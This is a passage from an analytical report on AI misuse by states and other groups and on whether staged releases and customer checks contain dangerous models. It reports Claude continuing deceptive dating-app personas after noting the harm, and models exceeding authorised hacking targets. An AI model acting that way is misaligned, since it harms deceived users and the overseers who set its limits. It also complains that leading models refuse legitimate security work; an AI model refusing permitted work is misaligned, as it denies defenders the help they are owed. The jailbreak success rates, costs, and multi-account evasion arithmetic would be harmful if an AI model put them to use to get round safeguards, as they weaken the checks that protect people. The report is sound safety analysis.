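| Hits on a parked, brightly coloured car | 70% | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Hits on the same kind of car at road speed | 20% | 47% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Hits across all nine levels of difficulty | 13% | 20% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

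For comparison, the best players of GeoGuessr, a game where people guess locations from street images, have a median error of 151 km. The tasks differ slightly, because players can look around the scene while the models had only a single photograph.

A median error of 20 km is far too large for the police to find someone's home, but at least one model placed 135 of the Twitter users, or 8%, within a kilometre of home. Most of them had mentioned a street, a campus building or a similar clue. Anthropic attributes 23 of the 135 mostly to luck, which leaves about one user in fifteen. If the same rate held, a security service with a million anonymous critics could identify the neighbourhoods of tens of thousands of them, though the sample was small, American and from 2010.

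The drone results are less alarming. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, surrounded by decoys or trying to escape. The simulation was also much simpler than a battlefield, and software is only one part of a weapon. But the models worked without the human engineers and real test flights that a weapons programme would have, so Anthropic regards the results as a minimum.

Kimi K3 is the only open-weight model in the table, so it matters most for the question of access barriers. It roughly matched Sonnet 5 at finding people but was poor at guiding drones. A government could therefore already use a public model for part of the work of tracing its critics, but it would still gain a lot from a better model if it wanted autonomous weapons. Anthropic designed these tests and uses them to argue that democracies should protect their advantage in chips, so independent tests would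 make the comparison more convincing.

### Influence

Russian state media used Claude to help prepare articles. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of a Russian state news network, fed Claude Moldovan news, opinion polls and opposition posts. Anthropic traced the resulting articles to Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. Other pro-Kremlin outlets repeated them, so that one claim seemed to have several independent sources. Before Moldova's parliamentary election on 28 September 2025, the same person spread invented and defamatory claims about President Maia Sandu.

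The campaign's known effect is small. Anthropic found one Telegram post that exactly matched Claude's text, and it had about 2,000 views. RIA Novosti also ran slightly altered versions of the headlines, which may have reached many more people. Sandu's party kept its majority in the election. The campaign might have changed some votes, but there is no public evidence that it did, and Russia was running other operations against her party at the same time.

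A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached a wider audience because it had a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, which the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner Group had created in 2017. The operation's local coordinator used Claude to write daily scripts that praised the government and Wagner and attacked the opposition and France. The coordinator also used Claude to draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and then to score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss.

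This case comes closer to political control than the Moldovan one. The operation also kept files on opposition politicians and forged documents from the defence ministry and the gendarmerie. The coordinator asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke security forces into acting against them, but Claude refused. Anthropic rated the operation four on a six-step scale of how far influence operations spread, the highest rating it gave any case in the report.

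Most of the other operations reached few real people. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites and attracted little visible interest. A Turkish company that ran a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysia recorded millions of views for one official's account, but the figures came from the company itself, whose software was designed to create artificial views. AI lowered the cost of producing the articles and accounts, but it could not get people to read and trust them.

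A ruler with a state broadcaster already has an audience, so AI-generated propaganda is more useful to him than to a newcomer. Opponents of governments have tried the same methods with less success. In Bangladesh, one supporter of the ousted Awami League used 29 Claude accounts to invent at least 300 news stories for rural voters, but Anthropic found no sign that the stories spread beyond the channels that published them. People linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude imitate a real activist in live conversations with his contacts. They also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. This could endanger those people, but it did not bring the group closer to power.

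### Hacking

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), says the hackers attacked about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people made a handful of important decisions in each attack.

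Claude sometimes gave the hackers passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so they had to check its output. Some outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces they could use to check its account. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every type of attacker it had investigated, from state services to individuals, now worked in a similar way.

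The most extensive of the newer cases is a Russian-aligned campaign labelled GTG-20006, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Anthropic says its evidence fits public reports linking the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments regard as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The campaign targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

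The hackers stole emails from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. They also took the complete development software for a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. AI handled much of the work, including choosing whom to deceive and sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products detected the hackers' malware, AI agents rewrote it until the products no longer detected it.

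All this could help Russia on the battlefield, and identity records could help anyone trying to track a population. But stealing a ministry's emails does not let the thief issue the ministry's orders.

Private individuals can now do some of the same things. One French-speaking activist used stolen access to Claude to break into at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics, including parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist then published a site where anyone could look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. Such a site could seriously harm a democracy by frightening people out of politics, but it didn't give the activist political office or command of any forces.

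In November 2026, several US government agencies discovered that hackers had broken into their systems. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that one of these systems, which held no classified material, analyses public information for the CIA and at least two other agencies. Another was the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country use to share information about suspects. Hackaday (2026) also reports intrusions at the Treasury's financial crimes unit and the Defense Department's Cyber Defense Command.

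Some of the hackers are thought to have used Artex, a publicly available agent framework for finding and exploiting security flaws. The evidence about who they were, and whether they used Artex, differs from one system to another:

| System | Reported damage | Suspected attackers | Was it Artex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spy agencies' analysis of public information | Exposure of unclassified data | China-linked hackers | Probably |
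| FBI crime database | A breach of unknown extent | China-linked hackers | Probably |
| Agriculture Department | Access to a system for paying farmers | China-linked hackers | Possibly |
| Cyber Defense Command | An intrusion with little impact | Nobody named | Probably |
| Treasury's financial crimes unit | Access to a limited part of its systems | Nobody named | No public evidence |

These claims come mostly from anonymous officials. On 24 November, investigators did not know who had entered the spy agencies' system, although early signs pointed to China. But by 4 December, officials were "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers had done it, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). None of the affected agencies had publicly named a culprit, according to India TV News' *CIA, FBI systems allegedly breached by China-linked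 hackers using AI tool*, and China routinely denies such accusations.

The use of Artex is weak evidence that China was responsible. A Chinese engineer released it, but anyone could download it, and criminals have used it too. It is also unclear what the hackers achieved. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* notes that they may have been probing for weaknesses, much as Chinese hackers have in the past. Officials and experts found it unusual that so many break-ins succeeded in different places at once.

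The United States also had several technical failures that month. A fault grounded flights nationwide for hours, Microsoft's email service went down, and customers had trouble with several large banks. Many people suspected a cyberattack, but the Newsweek article *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking the outages to Artex. The causes that investigators had identified were separate technical problems, such as the faulty networking equipment that grounded the flights. Officials later said that hackers had not caused a days-long failure of the National Security Agency's internal network either.

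The outages are still a useful guide to what sabotage on this scale might do. They disrupted life for millions of people and embarrassed the government, and President Trump dismissed his cyber director after the resulting criticism. But nobody used the confusion to challenge his control of the state.

### What an AI company can see

Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices on its own service. It cannot see what people do with open-weight models on private computers, and its own cases show that governments run models this way. The Chinese researcher who wrote the air-defence software was also running a separate model on an internal network. Klein told Axios that some users switch to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards and bans become too inconvenient.

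Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases to report, so they don't show how common such misuse is. Careless people are probably overrepresented as well. The Iranian propagandists, for example, hid their location with foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude where they worked. A more disciplined intelligence service would be harder to identify and might never appear in a report.

The definition of misuse also affects which countries appear in lists of banned accounts. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so officials there break its rules by using it at all. A government that builds its own AI, or buys it under a contract that permits military use, does not count as a misuser. Anthropic mentions in its study of weapons that Ukraine has attack drones that steer themselves over the last few hundred metres after a pilot has chosen the target. These drones are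 among the clearest examples of AI in a real war, but a list of banned accounts would not include them.

An AI company can also usually see a project while people are building it, but not once they are using it. Anthropic could read the instructions for Lakana 360, but it could not see whom the Malian authorities arrested. It had to rely on public sources to learn how far propaganda had spread. Its reports are therefore much better evidence of what people tried to do than of what they achieved.

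Finally, Anthropic has an interest in appearing vigilant and in showing that its models are powerful. Some of its findings have outside support. Microsoft had already described the Russian-aligned hackers' attacks through hotel Wi-Fi, and investigators who track Wagner supplied the tip about the radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic also admits to embarrassing failures, such as a Chinese case in which Claude complied across many sessions without intervention, which makes the report more believable. But the report is the only source for several cases.

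### Who gained power

People already in power gained the most. Mali's intelligence service got a national surveillance system, and Chinese and Iranian security agencies could watch more people with fewer staff. The Central African government got flattering daily radio coverage, though its Russian backers probably gained at least as much influence over the country as the president did. In each case the state already had something AI could not provide, such as access to phone networks, police who could make arrests or a radio station people listened to.

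The hackers mostly stole information or caused disruption. The Russian-aligned campaign and the federal breaches may have helped one state against another, but neither gave a foreign government control over any part of its target. The activist who attacked European parties exposed thousands of people but gained no authority over them.

No outsider in these cases gained territory through AI. The Yemeni engineers came closest to giving an armed group a new weapon, but their one known test seems to have failed. In Ukraine, two state armies are fighting over territory with drones that use some AI, but it would be very hard to separate the effect of the software from that of the drones, artillery and soldiers.

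The gaps in the evidence affect these judgements differently. Governments are probably doing much more AI surveillance than has been reported, because it is easy to hide and open-weight models are good enough for much of it. A dramatic success by an armed group, such as capturing a province, would be hard to miss. But if AI had only helped the group plan its attack or intercept the army's messages, outsiders might never learn that AI was involved.

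## Can a developer keep a dangerous model to trusted users?

Almost none of the misuse that Anthropic has reported involved its Mythos models. One likely reason is that few people could use them. Anthropic had chosen a staged release, in which a developer first gives a model to a few trusted users and then widens access in steps.

The developer has to decide whom to admit and how to check them. It also needs a plan for the restricted period, such as repairing software the model could attack, testing safeguards, or preparing the people who would have to deal with misuse. It also has to decide what would justify wider access, which could be a good test result or a rival model that makes the restriction pointless.

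None of this works if the weights leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. It also says that serious research into a model's effects on society generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

### GPT-2

The first prominent staged release began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of coherent text. Researchers at the time usually shared their models, but OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, training code and training data. OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and abusive posts.

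Over the next nine months, OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights):

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the published version | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Some researchers could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
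| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI used the gaps between GPT-2 releases to study risks and benefits, and worked with four research institutions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for causes such as white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full version's text, but considered this too unreliable to use on its own.

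When OpenAI published the full model, its partners had confirmed that it could be misused, and nobody had a dependable defence. The company was more willing to go ahead because the gain in the credibility of the output was small. It also wanted to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no examples of them doing so. This does not show that the restriction prevented harm. The version that had been public since August wrote almost as convincingly, so GPT-2 was probably less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, as many language researchers had suspected from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described their reaction as largely negative. Some said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract publicity.

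The restriction lasted as long as it did partly because competitors cooperated. By August, OpenAI knew of several groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a full-size model. Hugging Face decided against releasing a large version, and so did a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that had built a similar model. By November, other developers had released larger models. A hostile intelligence service that replicated GPT-2 would have had no reason to tell OpenAI.

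### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic used the restricted period for a more specific purpose, repairing software flaws, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model could find and exploit such flaws, so Anthropic gave it to organisations that could fix them, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. Partners used the model as a service, so they did not receive a copy of the weights.

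Anthropic announced no plans to sell the model more widely, but it published a 244-page model card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never published one for a model it was not releasing commercially.

Once a software flaw is repaired, it stays repaired even if an attacker gets the model the next day. Glasswing could therefore do lasting good even if the barrier failed after a few months. GPT-2's restricted period had no such lasting benefit to offer, because no software patch can protect readers from persuasive text. A few months' head start for defenders also does little to protect critics whom a government wants to trace from their public posts, because the government doesn't need a software flaw to do so.

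By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic did not say how many had been repaired, but it said the bottleneck was now verifying, reporting and patching so many. Until the flaws are patched, attackers have a reason to steal a list of them.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used Mythos to find and patch more than 270 flaws, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. The article also reports that some older models can find many of the same bugs more slowly. Mythos may therefore have sped up repairs that were already possible.

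In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic also said in June that it could not safely release a model like Mythos to everyone, because it lacked good enough safeguards and, as far as it knew, no other developer had them either. So it offered the same underlying model in two forms. The public version, Claude Fable, has safeguards that block or limit work in risky areas, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos.

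In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company normally keeps data from customers' use of Mythos for 30 days to look for misuse. Some approved customers whose contracts rule out data retention are exempt for now.

### The Discord group that reached Mythos

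Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised people had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. Most of the story came from one source, whom Bloomberg described only as a person familiar with the matter.

By this account, the users belonged to a private server on the chat service Discord, where members looked for information about unreleased AI models. One of the users worked for a contractor and had permission to use Anthropic's tools for evaluating models. The group guessed where Mythos was online based on how Anthropic had stored earlier models. Some of the information the group needed came from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI systems.

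The group regularly used Mythos for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and not for hacking. The source said the members wanted to play with new models, and claimed they could also access other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside supplier's systems. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic had found no sign of access beyond the contractor's environment or of damage to its own systems. Landymore's *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Dangerous New Mythos AI* reports a broader denial, that Anthropic had found no evidence of unauthorised access to Mythos at all. The group's story is consistent with the denial in The Decoder but not with the one Landymore reports.

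Tom's Hardware suggests that the group kept to simple tasks so that Anthropic would not notice it. If so, the group expected Anthropic to spot suspicious requests but not unauthorised users. An intelligence service could be just as cautious while testing its access, then use the model for something much worse.

The group relied on a contractor's access and on information from Mercor, which hackers had breached through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that other hackers had already compromised. It did not have to deceive any of the banks or technology companies that Anthropic had chosen as partners, so checking Glasswing's partners carefully would not have prevented this. Suppliers have caused other problems too. One outside partner had built all four of the cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find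 four models* (Stan, 2026).

Each organisation given access is another way for an outsider to reach the model, just as each added conspirator is another possible leak. If each organisation had an illustrative 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use the model, the chance of at least one doing so in a year would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. The real chance would vary, since a bank's security is probably better than a small contractor's, but a developer cannot quadruple its list of users and expect the risk to stay the same.

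The group could use the model only through a service, so Anthropic could end the group's access once it found the account they were using. But an intruder who had spent those days using the model to look for flaws would still have whatever it had found.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI planned to sell its Astra model to the public and restrict only the model's most dangerous abilities. On 1 September 2026, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge dangerous abilities.

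OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model can reach this level in either of two ways. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. In tests, Astra escaped a browser's protective isolation and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

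OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model itself failed to refuse about one in twelve, although OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitoring.

OpenAI first gave full access to Astra's hacking abilities to a small group of "alpha testers". A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that they included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name these organisations. OpenAI would decide when to admit more defenders, and said it would do so once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration".

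Two days later, OpenAI began giving the restricted version to some cybersecurity customers, with other paying customers to follow. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company excluded people on the free and cheapest plans. Security professionals can apply for more through OpenAI's Daybreak programme. By November, there were three main levels of access:

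| Level | Who can get it | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid account | Customers on all but the cheapest paid plan | Astra, with safeguards against advanced hacking requests |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | General models with fewer restrictions on defensive work, including Astra for some |
| Daybreak Red | Approved researchers and people who test systems by attacking them | Specialised hacking models, with the newest reserved for a few customers at first |

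Admission to Daybreak Red matters most. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports tests of the previous generation of models on advanced hacking requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for an ordinary user and 2% for a Daybreak Blue user. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Daybreak Red users could use, completed 95%.

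OpenAI checks applicants' identities, makes them sign legal declarations and monitors what they do. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that confirms a login. The key would stop many people who had stolen only a password, but it would do less against someone like the contractor in the Discord group, who had genuine access and shared its benefits with friends.

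In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for selected Daybreak Red customers. By default, these customers can send requests from their own software only over approved networks. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that OpenAI trained the model to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised. In a test that surrounded a difficult task with easy but forbidden targets, the model went beyond its authorised targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. This training should prevent accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, but it offers less protection against a customer who lies about which systems he may attack.

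### How long a head start lasts

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In September, OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating, and Google gave its new Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first. All three companies were then limiting access to powerful models, but each could restrict only its own. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, attackers will be able to use it without any company's approval.

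Defenders may not finish their work in that time. Mozilla patched more than 270 Firefox flaws that it had found with Mythos, yet an early search with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high in severity. Some of them may have been in newer code. Even so, a better model can find flaws that an earlier one missed, so a search by one good model does not make a browser safe.

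Mozilla has since fixed many of these flaws too, and most people's browsers update themselves. A ministry that runs an old payroll system, or a power company that cannot easily shut down its control computers, will take much longer to benefit from such fixes. Someone planning to disrupt a capital would look for systems like these. However, neither GPT-6 Cyber nor Astra could break into the best-protected targets in OpenAI's own tests.

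### Who gets the advantage

Staged release favours the organisations that a developer already knows. Every launch partner in Glasswing was based in the United States, and two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. The European Union had no access in April, although its leaders had met Anthropic at least three times since the announcement. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access by June.

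Outsiders cannot easily check whether the selection is fair. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes that Anthropic did not name the new partners or their countries. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in whom it admits. Fortune reports that the company regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue.

Anthropic can fairly reply that people outside the programme also benefit. When Apple or Mozilla repairs a flaw, anyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries with no partner. The reply is less convincing for software a government has written for itself, such as a tax database or an electoral register. Nobody else is likely to search it for flaws, so a government without access has to search it with a weaker model.

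Excluded defenders also object that the restrictions hurt them more than they hurt attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many have had leading models refuse legitimate security work. OpenAI has warned that Astra's safeguards may interrupt even tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, around 100 security researchers signed an open letter arguing that the ban took the best models away from defenders without removing any real risk, The Next Web reports.

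The researchers' complaint about lost access is convincing. Anthropic itself said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It had by then given access, or was about to, to roughly 200 organisations, at most about one in a thousand of those that would need it. The researchers' claim that restrictions remove no real risk is less convincing while no public model can do the same work, because an attacker without access has to use something worse.

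Developers still help some of the people they exclude. OpenAI lets approved security firms use its models on behalf of customers, who receive the findings but cannot use the model themselves. Anthropic sells a tool, now running on Mythos 5.2, that scans a customer's software and suggests repairs. These arrangements let more people benefit without giving out many more accounts, but customers still have to afford the service and trust the firm with their software.

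Governments can override a company's choices about who can use its model. The US government used an export-control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after the government approved. A foreign government that relied on such a model to protect its networks would have to consider that the US government could cut off its access during a crisis.

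Staged release also creates the exclusive access that Forethought considers a risk factor for coups. The US government was among those with access to Astra. OpenAI can verify that an official works for a real agency with real networks to defend, but it cannot verify what a president will later order that agency to do with the model.

Admitting more organisations reduces this danger, even though it gives intruders more ways in. If only a company's executives and one government can use a model, nobody else can use it to find and repair the flaws that those executives or that government might exploit. Two hundred organisations with different owners, some abroad, would be much harder to draw into a plot, and many would use the model to strengthen the systems that plotters might attack. The restriction does keep the model from a junta like Niger's, which is unlikely to pass vetting, until the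 junta finds a careless supplier or a comparable model becomes public.

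## Do checks on ordinary customers stop determined misuse?

Anyone with a bank card in a supported country can open an account to use most closed models. The developer has not vetted these customers, so it relies on several layers of checks to stop them from misusing the model. The checks block many careless or unskilled people and make misuse slower and more expensive for everyone else. A patient attacker with money can usually keep some access, though sometimes only to a weaker model than he wanted.

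### What each layer can detect

The checks begin when a customer signs up. A developer can turn away people from certain countries, compare customers' payment and connection details, and ask customers to prove who they are. Anthropic can ask for this proof when it notices signs of abuse, such as someone reselling Claude or using it from China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check.

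These checks apply to the account holder, who may be acting for somebody else. One account that reached Claude through anonymous American connections belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of those customers spent about an hour using Claude to write a grant application for a state-associated laboratory. The application proposed research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

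Some people use a model without knowing it. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own. One of these customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese army, submitted data from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person under surveillance was behaving abnormally. Engineers writing software for a Chinese city's police force also reached Claude this way. Anthropic could not have checked these customers' identities, because they had no accounts with it.

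Trained refusals depend on what the model can detect in the conversation. OpenAI can set Astra to refuse a wider range of hacking requests from accounts it considers risky, but a harmful project can consist entirely of harmless-looking conversations. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps, which claimed that all their users were human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play, so Claude almost always continued. In a few cases it continued even after noting the harm in its reasoning. A ruler who wanted thousands of fake supporters could probably give a model equally harmless-looking instructions.

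Developers also run filters, separate programs that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Filters have trouble with work that has both good and bad uses. Two researchers in state-backed programmes used Claude to study and redesign toxins, and Anthropic's biological filter let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons, and this research could also have produced new painkillers. The company concluded that filters alone cannot separate the two uses, and that only trusted users should get the most advanced help with biology. Surveillance software is hard to filter for the same reason, because either a phone company's billing department or the secret police could use a program that matches phone records to names.

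A developer that monitors a customer over many conversations can notice a pattern that no single request reveals. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a user can combine permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and products into a harmful project, so it monitors more of the context around each request from users it considers risky. But a developer can connect only the records it has kept and recognised as related. Anthropic says researchers linked to hostile states have abused contracts under which it keeps no data, and have turned to other models when one would not help.

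A developer that detects misuse can close the account, but the customer keeps any software he has already made, as happened in Mali and Yemen. He can also open another account under a false name or buy access from a reseller.

A developer can also report a customer to the authorities. This may work against a criminal in a country whose police want to catch him, but it does little against someone who works for that country's government. Warning other companies can be more useful. After Anthropic found the dating apps, it told the other AI companies whose models the studio was using.

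### How long safeguards last against expert testers

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help its developer has tried to block. Testers look especially for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, because a serious project needs a long series of answers.

By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute also compared two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

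Both tests concerned biological weapons, one of the areas that developers defend best. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards for biological requests, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The time needed also varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

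Davies attributes the progress to companies' spending on safeguards, since more intelligent models have not proved much harder to break. In a public competition to attack AI models, differences in ability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well the models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). A developer that releases a more capable model without improving its safeguards may therefore give attackers access to greater capabilities for the same effort.

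For someone who wants to control a country, the 10-minute figure is probably more relevant than the seven-hour one. Propaganda and files on dissidents fall outside biology and hacking, the two areas where developers have worked hardest on safeguards.

Even in hacking, experts still get past the safeguards within hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test.

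OpenAI's system card for the next model, GPT-5.6, describes similar results. The security company Penligent reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it learned about, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such tools could reduce the expert work needed to jailbreak each new model.

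An outsider would probably need longer than these testers did. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, models with some protections removed, and access to the reasoning of its monitoring systems. It also switched off some enforcement that could cost an ordinary customer their account halfway through an attempt. An intelligence service would face the same obstacles, but it could assign a whole team to the problem for months.

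Attacks that need few resources also work against some models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, written for the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined mostly public jailbreak methods into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-designed ones. In July 2026 they tried these on four leading models, using harmful requests about hacking and about chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area.

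| Model | Universal jailbreaks among the random attacks | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks among the expert attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | None found | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | None found | 0 |

These models may still be breakable despite the two zeros, because Timm and colleagues left out the often more powerful attacks that adapt to a model's replies. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used an automated system to try 7,826 harmful requests on Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. He concluded that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". Still, getting some forbidden answers after many attempts helps an attacker less than having a method that works nearly every time.

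The differences between companies matter because an attacker can choose the one with the weakest safeguards. Employees of the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities until its safeguards spoiled their results. According to Anthropic, they then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Zhipu got much of what it wanted from those models.

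UK AISI does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving others time to prepare. This works only if every company with a model at that level has good safeguards.

### Thousands of accounts

Someone who loses one account can continue with another. Suppose each attempt to get round the safeguards has a 5% chance of success, and after each failed attempt there is a 10% chance that the attacker loses the account. An attacker with a single account succeeds before losing it about 34% of the time, because 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.34. With five accounts, the chance of at least one success rises to 88%.

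These percentages are invented, and the calculation treats every attempt as independent, although an attack that fails on one account will often fail on the next. Even so, an attacker can buy spare accounts in bulk, and they let him learn from his failures.

The sellers are proxy services, which pass customers' requests on to a model and hide where the requests came from. Anthropic says these services open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen bank cards. Most of what it has published about them comes from its investigations of distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on huge numbers of another model's answers.

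Anthropic described one such campaign in a letter of 10 June 2026 to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, who lead the two parties on the US Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic wrote that operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Euronext carried a news report on the letter. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, the operators mainly sought Claude's skill in software engineering and in long tasks.

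That makes about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day over the 45 days. Anthropic's figures for other companies allow the same calculation:

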